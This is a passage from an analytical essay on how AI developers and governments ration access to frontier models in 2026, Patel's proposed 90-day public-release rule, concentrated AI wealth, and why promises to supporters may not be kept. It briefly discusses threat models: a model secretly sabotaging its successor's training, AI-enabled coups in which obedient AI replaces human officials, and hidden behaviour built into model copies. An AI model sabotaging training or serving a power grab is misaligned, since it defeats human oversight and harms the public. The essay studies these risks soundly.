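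Foreign competition may also shorten the head start. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that restricting access put the US lead at risk, in a dispute covered by Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On July 17, less than six weeks after Fable 5's release, the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. However, general performance is an imperfect guide to hacking ability, and even a few weeks could matter to a defender with a patch nearly ready.

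The September letter made a separate complaint, that keeping the rules secret helps the largest developers. A company that has read a draft can prepare its tests and plan a launch around the 30-day review, while a smaller competitor may learn what officials want only when they ask for it. The planned exemption for open models could spare some small developers this problem, but they can't rely on it without seeing its terms.

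The government has a reasonable argument for classifying the tests, since a hostile state could use them to learn which abilities American officials look for and which they might miss. That argument applies less well to the rest of the framework, because the government could explain how a company applies, who decides and how long a decision takes without revealing anything about the tests.

Secret rules may also discourage recipients from criticising those who give them access. In the licensing example, a firm lost $55 million a year when the developer moved its licence to a rival. A bank that depends on Mythos would have a similar reason to keep quiet about a defect in the model or an unfair decision by officials, especially if it could lose access without explanation.

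There is no clear public case of a recipient staying silent for this reason. The June episode is partial evidence against such silence, because Amazon's researchers documented the weakness in Fable 5 even though Amazon was a Glasswing partner. But Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing and owns part of the company, so it has less to fear than an ordinary customer. The episode also shows that disclosing a weakness can lead to lost access. After the government learned of the researchers' report, every Glasswing partner that had Mythos 5 lost it for at least two weeks.

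### Whether any recipient was chosen as a reward

No direct public evidence shows that Anthropic, OpenAI or the government chose a recipient to reward its support. Some of the choices would fit such a motive, since two of Anthropic's investors, Amazon and Google, were among the eleven launch partners. They and Microsoft also offer Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services. But these companies would also be obvious choices for a purely defensive programme, because so many other organisations rely on their systems.

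The government's choices are harder to assess because OpenAI's announcement does not name the 20 or so companies that received GPT-5.6 first, and Anthropic did not name the American organisations that regained Mythos 5. Nationality clearly mattered in June, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration was keeping the most powerful models even from allied countries. But a preference for American organisations does not show that the administration favoured its friends. To test for favouritism, outsiders would need the names of the companies accepted and refused, and criteria written before the decisions.

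More people have suspected the government of punishing a developer than of rewarding one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the June order continued a feud that began when Anthropic sought limits on military uses of Claude. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which gives the suspicion some support. However, two weeks later the government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though it had no comparable feud with OpenAI. It treated OpenAI more gently, but that may be because it could delay GPT-5.6 before launch, whereas Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the weakness.

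There is better evidence that the government gained bargaining power over developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned before the June order that a government able to block a release could demand concessions, including restrictions on speech. When Anthropic announced the return of its models, it promised officials earlier access to future ones, dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this continued previous cooperation, and all of it was for security work. The promises therefore don't show that officials sought political favours, though a government could use the same power to get them.

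Whether the system is formally voluntary matters less if developers expect to be punished for refusing. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic before it "voluntarily" limited GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) goes further and calls the system involuntary licensing in practice. OpenAI said a short preview was the best route to a wide release, and it got clearance within two weeks. Both explanations may be true, because cooperating is the fastest route to release if officials can block a company that refuses.

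### Models that developers keep for themselves

A model's developer gets the longest early access, since it can use the model as soon as training ends and never has to sell it. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the April announcement, when the company said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel expects this gap between internal and public models to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2, 2026), he argues that even a constant delay will matter more as progress speeds up. For example, an internal model that is three months ahead of the public one is about 19% better if capability on some measure doubles every year, but twice as good if it doubles every three months.

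Patel also expects the delay to lengthen. A public release requires misuse filters, legal work, secure arrangements with cloud companies and training the model in skills, such as designing slides, that the developer doesn't need for its own research. That effort slows the developer's use of AI to build better AI. Releases may also become unpopular once models can replace office workers, which Patel thinks is a year or two away. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first also has less reason to sell its current model.

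A strong reason to doubt this forecast is that developers need money now. Anthropic has large computing bills to pay within a year, and it would lose customers if rivals sold much better models. This competition should keep developers bringing new models to market. The pressure to sell would weaken if investors agreed to fund the race without sales, or if one developer got so far ahead that even its older models were the best available.

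Patel's remedy builds on an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested a law to stop a developer from using a newly trained model to build a better one for the first 60 to 90 days. Patel would require the developer to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. He believes this would show governments and the public what AI can do, keep the leading company from gaining too much power, and give outsiders time to find faults.

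The rule would let companies add safeguards before releasing a model to the public. Patel accepts that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. For example, he says Anthropic could use Mythos for its own research only if Fable was also available to the public. Under a 90-day rule, Anthropic could have started using Mythos 5 for its own research on September 7, or about three weeks later if the suspension did not count toward the 90 days.

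The main objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. A determined user might bypass the safeguards and get help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Patel replies that a company with such weak controls should not trust the model to build its successor either. In his view, safely letting AI develop more powerful AI requires solving every problem that a public release does, and more.

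This reply works best when the danger comes from the model itself. A model that might secretly sabotage its successor's training is dangerous inside the company whether or not the public can use it. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because criminals could use it. A company can keep criminals out of its offices more easily than out of a service with hundreds of millions of users, so a model could be safe enough for internal research but too dangerous to sell. The rule would then force the company to choose between releasing the model anyway and not using it for research.

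Patel would allow safeguards, which makes that choice easier but also reduces what the public gains. The developer could use the full model while everyone else had a version that refused the most valuable tasks. Outsiders would still learn a good deal from the restricted version, but a company that wanted the full model's ability to find software flaws would have to be chosen for a programme such as Glasswing.

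The rule would also have to bind every serious competitor. A developer that followed it could build at most about four generations a year if each had to help create the next, while a rival outside the law could move as fast as its computing power allowed. Patel wants the rule to cover the whole AI industry, but an American law could not bind Chinese laboratories without an agreement between the two governments.

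Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version of the waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei said the company would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. During that pause, it can start using a new model for this research after two weeks, while the public waits indefinitely. Patel's rule would prohibit this use until at least 90 days after the model's release.

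Patel's rule could also give the government more power over developers. A preview for 20 approved companies would not count as public deployment, so officials who delayed a release would also delay the developer's research on its next model. The delay would help if the model was unsafe, but developers would also have more to lose by displeasing the officials who approve releases.

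## What "unlimited wealth" could mean

A developer that controls advanced AI can offer its supporters money as well as access to the technology. AI company leaders predict very large gains in wealth, but they make several different claims about them.

The most modest claim is that everyone will have more goods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that the prices of many goods would eventually fall dramatically. Four months later he wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025). Elon Musk expects a "universal high income", according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*.

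A separate claim is that a few people will become extraordinarily rich. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps some of their customers could together be worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He puts the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller's fortune at about 2% of American output, while The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* puts it at 1.5%. A fortune of $3 trillion would equal about 10% of American output today.

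The boldest claim is that scarcity will end. Fortune (2026) reported Musk saying that people will be able to have whatever they want and money will become irrelevant. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In a July 2026 post quoted by Reece (2026), he asked what new economic models would help everyone thrive in a "post-scarcity world".

Goods could become much cheaper without scarcity ending. Altman expects the prices of luxury goods and land to rise, perhaps by more than other prices fall. He is also open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", which would be pointless if computing power were unlimited. Musk's April 2026 proposal, covered in Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”*, involves cheques from the federal government, which are useful only if things still have prices.

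### Why generosity might become cheap

Someone who owned most of a vast economy could make everyone else rich with a small part of it. Suppose world output grows 1,000-fold and all of it goes to the sole owner of a controlling developer. If the owner divides 1% equally among today's population, each person gets ten times today's average income. Davidson's figures imply that the world now produces about $100 trillion a year, or roughly $12,000 per person, so each person would get about $120,000 a year.

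The blogger Scott Alexander made fun of this argument in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2026). Since Amodei has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, Alexander joked, the worst that could happen to everyone else is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander thinks rule by a few oligarchs is unlikely in any case.

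The argument also assumes that the owner would hardly miss the money. Economists often assume that the benefit of wealth rises with its logarithm, so each tenfold increase in wealth adds the same benefit. Going from $50,000 to $500,000 is then worth as much to a person as going from $1 billion to $10 billion, although the second increase takes 20,000 times as much money.

The table applies this rule to the owner and to a recipient who earns the average income today and would live on the payment alone.

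| Share given away | Payment, in multiples of today's average income | Owner's loss, in steps | Recipient's gain, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.004 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 990 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Under logarithmic utility, an owner who gives away 1% of their wealth loses about 1/230 as much utility as each recipient gains. Giving away 99% is equivalent to two tenfold drops in wealth, such as falling from $1 million to $10,000. Equal sharing can therefore be a large loss for the owner, even though a small gift is not.

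The owner will still give only if they care about other people. Suppose the owner weights an average recipient's benefit at w and their own at 1. The owner then gives away the share s that maximises log(1 − s) + w × log(s), which is s = w/(1 + w). An owner with a w of 0.01 gives away about 1%, and one with a w of zero gives nothing. This share doesn't depend on the size of the economy, so growth makes a gift of 1% far more valuable to those who receive it but doesn't lead the owner to give a larger share.

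Logarithmic utility may overstate how much the very rich would miss their money. Amodei reports that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Someone with $1 trillion who did the same would keep $200 billion. Under logarithmic utility, that is a loss of 0.7 steps, the same as a fall from $50,000 to $10,000, but few people would expect the two losses to hurt equally. If the benefits of extra wealth shrink faster than logarithmic utility implies, an owner could give away most of a fortune and be little worse off.

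The same reasoning limits how much support a developer can buy. Someone who already has $1 billion gains only about 0.3 steps from another $1 billion. Paying everyone would also make private rewards less attractive. If people who refuse to help the developer receive $12,000 a year, an offer of $1.2 million is worth two steps to them. If they receive $120,000 anyway, the same offer is worth one. A developer that wants loyalty therefore has a reason to keep the payment to everyone small.

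### Growth, ownership and the wish for more

Output would take about 234 years to grow 1,000-fold at 3% a year. It would take 38 years at 20%, the upper end of the growth Amodei considers, and about ten years if output doubled annually, as in Binder's automated economy. But if world output only doubled, giving away 1% of it would provide about $240 a year for each person, which would not replace anyone's wages.

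The developer might also not capture most of the gains. If it kept only 2.2%, the share Nordhaus estimated that past innovators kept, customers could get most of the rest through lower prices, without relying on anyone's generosity.

The gains could instead go to a large group of investors. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once AI and robots can fully replace human workers, almost all income will go to the owners of capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. This measure runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

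Generosity works less well with many owners, because no single owner can make everybody rich. If 10,000 people owned the enlarged economy in equal parts, 1% of one owner's income would give each person in the world about $12 a year. Each owner could reasonably think that such a gift hardly mattered and leave the giving to the others.

Trammell and Patel also give a reason to doubt that owners who feel they have enough will keep their share of total wealth. Suppose two owners start equally rich and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends or gives away half of the income. After 50 years the first is about ten times as rich as the second, and after 100 years about a hundred times. Even if most owners are easily satisfied, those who keep reinvesting eventually own nearly everything.

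This outcome depends on politics as well as saving. Trammell and Patel assume that the rich will not give away wealth on an unprecedented scale, and they propose a global, highly progressive tax on capital to prevent the outcome. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that their scenario also requires that people remain the main owners of capital and that everyone respect private property indefinitely, however much one person owns.

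### What stays scarce

Growth cannot multiply everything 1,000-fold. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach while ignoring the million or so family homes around Kansas City. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, so these households could miss much of the rise in asset values. Someone living on $120,000 a year might get better medical care than any billionaire does now but be unable to afford a week at that beach.

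Producers can expand the supply of energy and computing power, but not instantly. On Conversations with Tyler (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*), Altman discussed why energy is the main constraint on building chips.

Demand for computing power may also keep up with any supply. Altman writes in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but he also thinks that the economic value of intelligence rises more than exponentially. If he is right about both, value grows faster than the resources spent. Each additional chip is then worth more than the one before, and owners of computing power will have no economic reason to stop wanting more.

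Some things are scarce because of how people value them. In the 1970s the economist Fred Hirsch called a good *positional* if its value to one person depends on others having less of it. Suppose Ann has $2 million, Ben has $1 million, and both would spend all they have on the only house on a bay. Ann outbids Ben and pays slightly more than $1 million. If both become 1,000 times richer, Ann still outbids Ben, but pays slightly more than $1 billion.

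Early access to AI is partly positional too, because a firm gains less from it when its competitors also have it. A promise that everyone will have excellent AI therefore can't satisfy a supporter who wants an advantage over competitors.

Political influence is another positional good, because an election has the same number of seats however much donors spend. Krugman cites a New York Times analysis which found that 300 billionaires supplied 19% of political contributions in the 2024 American election. If every donor gave ten times as much, the billionaires would still supply 19%. Amodei argues that ordinary citizens have influence in a democracy partly because the economy cannot run without them, and he worries that AI could change this. If AI did their work, they could be much richer than today and still have less say in how the government treats them.

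Alexander mocks people who dream of owning a bigger moon than everyone else. The wish may be silly, but more growth would not satisfy it.

### Wanting a share of everything

Some people may care about their share of all resources rather than the amount they have. To them, giving away 1% always means losing 1% of what they want, even after the economy has grown 1,000-fold. A government that fears a rival may think this way, because it needs to be stronger than the rival and gains no security if both double their forces. Someone with an unselfish goal, such as wanting as many happy people as possible to exist, could also put every additional resource to use.

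People who want the largest possible share will also take risks that others would refuse. Suppose the head of a developer can either accept 1% of the enlarged economy or take a 2% chance of controlling all of it, with an ordinary income of $120,000 a year if the attempt fails. Someone who wants the largest expected share will make the attempt, but someone with logarithmic utility will refuse, because success would raise their income by two tenfold steps and failure would lower it by about ten.

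In a discussion of the essay *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander argued that the head of an AI company would have to be exceptionally megalomaniacal to reprogram its models to obey one person, since that would mean risking prison when the alternative was becoming a trillionaire. Another participant replied that being a trillionaire is nothing compared with ruling everything humanity could ever reach. The disagreement is about the character of a few individuals, and population averages are a poor guide to it because people who compete to run AI companies or governments may want power more than most people do.

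### When money cannot buy the best AI

A supporter might take a large sum of money and plan to buy AI with it later. In a discussion of his essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson similarly argued that companies such as ASML could spend their share of the gains on AI and new physical technology.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that money buys only what the owner of the AI is willing to sell. He imagined that only one developer had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The developer would keep its best systems, sell its second-best, and refuse buyers who might use them to compete with it for resources. At first it would need cash to pay for raw materials and labour. Once it had built enough robots to supply itself and outgrow everyone else, cash would be almost worthless.

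A developer might refuse to sell even without such ambitions. If it makes the same product as its customers and its AI cuts costs drastically, as in the licensing example, no rival can afford to pay enough to make selling worthwhile for the developer.

Davidson replied that the developer's advantage would depend on how long it was the only seller. ASML could wait six months and deal with the next company to reach the same level. He thought hacking ASML would not help much, because the company keeps its most valuable knowledge in its employees' heads and on machines with no internet connection. Rebuilding its equipment with its suppliers' help would take many months. But he accepted that a developer able to hold back its rivals for years, perhaps by sabotage, would have a massive advantage, because ASML could no longer wait for a better offer.

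Money is therefore a good substitute for access while several developers compete, as they did in late 2026, but a poor one if a single developer stays far ahead. Kokotajlo's scenario also depends on robots that multiply within months, which nobody has built. But the weaker claim, that developers don't sell everything they have, is already true, as Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview showed.

Wealth also depends on someone enforcing the owner's rights. *On Owning Galaxies* compares future shareholders to the Aztecs, whose gold did not protect them from a stronger Spanish army. Alexander replies that money could well keep its value, because the people running AI companies and governments are mostly rich themselves and would have little time to design a new system. His argument is plausible, but it implies that everyone else's wealth would depend on what those people choose to preserve.

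An actor can also have control without wealth. American officials did not need to own any part of Anthropic to issue the order that led it to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. A supporter that mainly wants to use AI in the future may be safer with its own chips and a copy of a capable model than with more money, even though the copy will gradually fall behind newer models.

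## Why supporters might not be paid

A supporter usually has to help a controlling developer first and collect the reward later. Suppose a chipmaker's help is worth $100 million to a developer and costs the chipmaker $10 million. The developer promises to pay $30 million afterwards. Once the developer has the chips, paying would only make it $30 million poorer. A chipmaker that foresees this will refuse to help, and the two companies will miss a deal worth a combined $90 million to them. Economists call this a *commitment problem*, in which someone promises a reward while they need help but has to pay it after the need has passed.

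The developer may still pay if it expects to need the chipmaker again. Suppose the chipmaker's help is worth $100 million a year, the developer has promised to pay $30 million a year for it, and a broken promise ends all future help. Each year, the developer has a probability p of needing help again the next year. Breaking the promise saves $30 million now but gives up $70 million for each later year of help, which on average comes to a total of $70 million × p/(1 − p). The two amounts are equal when p is 0.3. More generally, a promise to hand over a share of the gain is credible only if p is at least as large as that share, so larger promises are harder to believe. A developer that promises 90%, for example, must be at least 90% likely to need help again.

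Governments that feared revolt have faced the same problem. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) draws on the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, who argued that elites share wealth to prevent revolutions. A promise made under threat of revolution is no longer credible once the threat passes. Elites can solve this by building the promise into institutions, such as the right to vote or constitutional social rights. People who have the vote can still defend their benefits after they can no longer revolt.

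Some people keep promises that nobody can enforce, and a much richer developer would hardly miss $30 million. But a promise of 30% of everything costs more as the developer's fortune grows, so a supporter who doubts the developer's character may do better to ask for a fixed sum.

### What a leader has to pay

How much supporters get also depends on how easily the leader can replace them. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) models this using selectorate theory. The *selectorate* is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the smallest group of them whose support can keep the leader in power. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate. In a dictatorship it may be the army's officers or the members of the ruling party.

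Suppose a leader needs 10 supporters out of 1,000 candidates and has $100 million a year to spend. A rival offers the supporters all $100 million in the first year, or $10 million each, to switch sides. After that year, the rival will choose a permanent coalition of 10 from the same 1,000 people. Nobody knows whom the rival will prefer, so a defector has a 1-in-100 chance of a lasting place. The present leader already knows which supporters to keep and can offer them a secure place.

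The leader only has to pay enough to make loyalty as attractive as defection. If g is the annual payment to each supporter, in millions of dollars, and people value next year's money at 90% of this year's, lifelong loyalty is worth 10g. Defection is worth $10 million immediately plus a 1% chance of later payments worth 9g. Setting 10g equal to 10 + 0.09g gives a payment of about $1.01 million. The leader spends $10.1 million a year on supporters and keeps almost $90 million, even though the rival offered them everything.

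The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of supporters and candidates, assuming that the leader pays only in cash and that supporters care only about money.

| Supporters needed | Candidates | Defector's chance of a lasting place | Leader's total payment a year | Payment to each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 2 | $18.2 million | $1.82 million |
| 10 | 100 | 1 in 10 | $11.0 million | $1.10 million |
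| 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $10.1 million | $1.01 million |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | $10.0 million | $5.01 million |

Patient supporters get less, because they care more about keeping their place. If supporters valued next year's money at only half of this year's, the leader in the main example would have to pay each of them about $5 million a year.

Having more supporters can also benefit people whose support the leader does not need. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader can spend $1,000 on a public good worth $20 to every member of society, or give the money to supporters. Ten supporters would prefer the cash because each would get $100, but 100 supporters would get only $10 each and prefer the public good. The leader switches at 50 supporters, when each share of the cash would be $20.

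A developer trying to become dominant is in the position of the rival. It can offer early helpers a great deal now, but may prefer other people once it is in control. An established developer can make more believable promises to its existing supporters, but has less reason to pay them well.

The 1-in-100 chance assumes that supporters don't know whom a rival would keep, but a rival's old friends or fellow believers may be much surer of their place. Rulers also share power more widely than the idea of a small coalition would suggest. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi found that African governments gave ministerial posts, even the most powerful ones, to ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their share of the population. They argue that rulers do this because excluded groups might revolt and insiders might stage coups, so the finding is reassuring mainly for groups that can threaten the ruler.

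### If AI replaces the supporters

Large organisations have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and 80,000 Hours notes that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders have to persuade these workers that the work is at least acceptable. Even dictators rely on a coalition to run the state and prevent uprisings, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that coalition members can abandon a leader they dislike.

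Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If a few people had exclusive access to AI that could do the work of staff, officials and soldiers, they would need little human help. A leader who had taken power with human support could later replace even close allies with AI. The scenario is speculative, since it requires AI far more capable than the models of 2025 and institutions that hand their work over to it.

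In the selectorate model, this would reduce the number of supporters a leader needs. When the number falls from ten to two, as in the last two rows of the table, the two who remain each get five times as much, because a rival could also split its offer among fewer people. The other eight get nothing, and the leader's total spending hardly changes. Spending falls to zero only when the leader can do without the last two. High pay for a few remaining experts would therefore be weak evidence that supporters as a group were secure.

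The public would lose too, because if automation reduced the coalition from 100 people to 10, the leader in the public-good example would stop providing the public good and pay cash to insiders instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies an argument like Amodei's to states, which have depended on their citizens for taxes and military service as well as labour. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) goes further and argues that elites with AI and capable robots would have no material interest in the population's health or education, or in paying it a basic income. He presents this as a worst case rather than a forecast.

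States that live on oil offer the closest existing comparison, because oil brings in money with few workers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, found that a government's response to the threat of revolution depends partly on where its revenue comes from. Governments that need their citizens' work are more likely to provide additional public goods, while those with other income are more likely to restrict freedoms that help opponents organise, such as freedom of assembly. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have a similar incentive to restrict these freedoms. The comparison is imperfect, since oil states still need people as soldiers and officials.

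Officials also restrain leaders by working slowly. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) model administrators who fear punishment for illegal acts after their ruler loses power. These administrators put little effort into unlawful orders, so the ruler may get better results from a lawful policy he likes less. This works only if enough administrators hold back together. An AI built to follow every order would not hold back for fear of punishment.

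AI could also spare rulers from having to choose between loyalty and competence. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost always end up badly informed and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. A ruler who could get good advice from an obedient AI system would have less reason to tolerate able, ambitious people.

However, developers could build AI that refuses unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect AI to be completely loyal to leaders by default, and expect public pressure for it to obey the law. If that pressure succeeded, replacing an official with AI could strengthen the check that Dragu and Polborn describe, because the AI's refusal would not depend on what its colleagues did. The outcome depends on who decides how the AI behaves and whether others can verify that behaviour.

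Supporters may also expect to be replaced and ask for more money now. In the main example, suppose there is a 50% chance each year that AI makes the supporters unnecessary, whoever is in charge. Future payments are then worth much less to them, so the leader has to pay each one about $5.5 million a year instead of $1.01 million. The total value of loyalty stays at about $10 million, but supporters receive it sooner. Supporters who did not foresee the change would accept $1.01 million a year and lose their place after two years on average, having received about $2 million.

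Foresight helps these supporters only because a rival would pay them to defect. If an official has no rival bidder and the leader could replace them with another human tomorrow, they can't demand an early payment just because a machine may take the job later.

### Whether the winners would split again

People who help a group exclude everyone else might worry that the group will exclude them next. Davidson raises this worry in his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world. Of 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 could form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

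The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) that the splitting can stop. In their model, a group can exclude the rest if it holds more than half of the total power. Excluded people never return, and nobody can make a binding promise. A group is stable if it contains no smaller stable group with more than half of its power.

When everyone has almost the same power but there are no exact ties, the first few stable group sizes follow from this rule. A group of one is stable. A group of two is unstable because the slightly stronger member has more than half of the power and can drop the other. A group of three is stable because, although any two members could drop the third, the weaker of the two would be dropped next and so refuses to take part. Groups of four, five and six are unstable because three members can take over and hold together.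 Even in a group of six, the three strongest have just over half of the power. A group of seven is stable because any three members have less than half of the power, and any four, five or six who took over would split again.

Each stable size is one more than double the previous size, so the sequence runs 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127. Among 100 people, a group needs at least 51 to take over, and the only stable size between 51 and 100 is 63. A bloc of 51 would split, and the winners would number 31 rather than 26, because a group of 26 would split again. The 20 members who expected to be left out would have good reason not to join.

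The model also implies that the 63 weakest people would form the ruling group. Each member wants the largest possible share of the group's power and so prefers weaker partners. A supporter who is slightly stronger than average can therefore be at greater risk than one who is slightly weaker.

This stability is fragile. If one of the 63 dies or leaves, 31 of the remaining 62 can take over and exclude the rest. A rise in one member's power can have the same effect. Three parties with 40%, 35% and 25% of the power would hold together, but if the strongest grew to 51%, it could drop the other two. A controlling developer whose lead keeps growing would eventually reach this point, so its partners can't rely on a result that assumes near-equality.

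A higher threshold for exclusion protects more people. If a group needed more than two thirds of the power to exclude others, the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 40, 61 and 92, so 92 of the 100 people would stay in. The threshold for a trading bloc could well be higher than half, because a bloc that cuts itself off loses some of its suppliers.

People also have to know who would be dropped. If the members of a 51-person bloc did not know, each would have a 31-in-51 chance of ending up with 1/31 of the total. Each member's expected share would be 1/51, more than the 1/63 a member of the stable group gets. Someone who wanted the largest expected share would join the bloc of 51, but most people would probably dislike a 39% chance of losing everything.

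Davidson gives four reasons why fear of a second split might not stop the first. One is that people may take the risk anyway, as coup leaders do when they set a precedent for their own removal. Another, which he finds especially compelling, is that a shared ideology such as democracy may unite the bloc, while no similar cause would unite a smaller group within it to break away. But the US administration has reportedly refused to share the most powerful models with allies, which suggests that countries with shared values may still deny each other access.

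He also suggests that members could use AI to commit themselves never to split. This would work only if no member could alter the AI or switch it off, and the strongest member is the most likely to be able to do so. His remaining reason, which he also finds compelling, is that the winner might be a single country whose government could stop any part of the economy from breaking away. That would protect citizens from one another but not from the government, which may be the party that made the promises.

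### What can make a promise credible

Supporters are harder to cheat if they act together. Suppose a leader with $100 million a year owes ten essential supporters $1 million each. Refusing to pay one saves $1 million if the others don't react, but costs the leader about $90 million a year if they all leave. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows that leaders who answer to nobody can credibly recruit only limited support. Such leaders do better if they organise their supporters into a court that could depose them.

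Accepting such limits can make a ruler stronger. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* recounts the argument by the economists North and Weingast that the English Crown, after limiting its own power, could borrow far more, at lower cost, to fight wars with France. A wider commitment to property rights, which supported economic growth, also helped.

A court or council needs real power for this to work. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state, so that those elites can challenge the dictator. By the same reasoning, an advisory board that could not withhold money, chips or permission from a developer would do little for the developer's supporters. Even a powerful court could no longer restrain a leader who had stopped needing any of its members.

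A supporter who doesn't want to rely on the developer's word can ask for payment in advance. The developer then has to trust the supporter, who could keep the money without helping. The two can limit their risk by dividing the $30 million into ten payments of $3 million, each for a tenth of the chips. But some help, such as a regulator's approval of a merger, can't be divided. A developer may also have little cash until it succeeds. And money paid early is less useful if a single developer later controls the best AI and won't sell it.

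A developer without cash can give its supporters shares in the company. A court can enforce a shareholder's rights, and the founders can't pay themselves a dividend without paying the other holders of the same shares. But the founders might still dilute a supporter's stake. A supporter with 1 million of 100 million shares owns 1% of the company, but only 0.1% if it issues another 900 million to its founders. The founders could also move the best models to a separate company. Company law restricts both tactics, so shares protect supporters well while courts are independent and can see what the company is doing, but poorly against a government that can change the law.

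A right to early access is harder to enforce than a right to money. Carvalho notes that customers might struggle to prove that a developer had handicapped the AI it supplied. A developer may also be unable to keep its promise, as Anthropic was when the US government restricted Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

A recipient with its own chips and a copy of the model is guaranteed a minimum level of access, since nobody outside can cut it off. But the copy won't give it a lasting lead, because newer models will overtake it. If the best models double in capability each year on some measure, a three-year-old copy will be an eighth as capable as the newest model on that measure. The recipient also needs electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips, and it may be unable to tell whether the developer has built hidden behaviour into the copy. Developers also have reasons to refuse, because they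 can't take a copy back and the recipient might leak it or use it to compete with them.

A customer with several suppliers can respond to a broken promise by switching. It is most vulnerable after reorganising its work around one AI. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose an AI saves a firm $5 million a year. Before adopting it, the firm would pay at most that much. If the firm then dismissed its staff, and returning to its old methods would cost an extra $3 million a year, a sole supplier could charge it up to $8 million a year. A second supplier with an equally good AI would prevent this if switching were cheap.

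Rival suppliers offer no protection if they merge or collude, which Carvalho thinks could be easy when there are few of them. They may also be subject to the same government. Buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI did not protect customers when American officials restricted both companies' newest models in June 2026. Foreign suppliers and open-weight models protect better against such restrictions, and Carvalho argues that threats to cut off access would no longer be effective if anyone could run advanced AI cheaply. For similar reasons, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their systems' capabilities with several independent parties and that governments buy critical AI from more than one provider.

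A supporter depends least on courts or goodwill when it owns something the developer keeps needing. If a developer earns $100 million a year with a chipmaker's products and $20 million without them, breaking its promise could cost it $80 million a year, because the chipmaker could cut off supply. This threat weakens as the developer finds alternatives. Once the developer can earn $90 million with its own chips, being cut off would cost it only $10 million, and the chipmaker can no longer count on receiving a promised $30 million. The developer could also weaken the chipmaker's position temporarily by stockpiling chips, or permanently by using AI to design and build good ones.

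*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that this kind of leverage can last a long time. It models bargaining between people and AI systems rather than between supporters and a developer, but dependence matters in both cases. A small group that controls what the AI needs, such as computing and its supply chain, stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent. That is a low standard, however, and the group's share of the gains could fall long before then. Its members would benefit from trading their leverage for shares, chips or votes while they still have it. Everyone else has less to bargain with and depends much earlier on the AI having been built to serve them.

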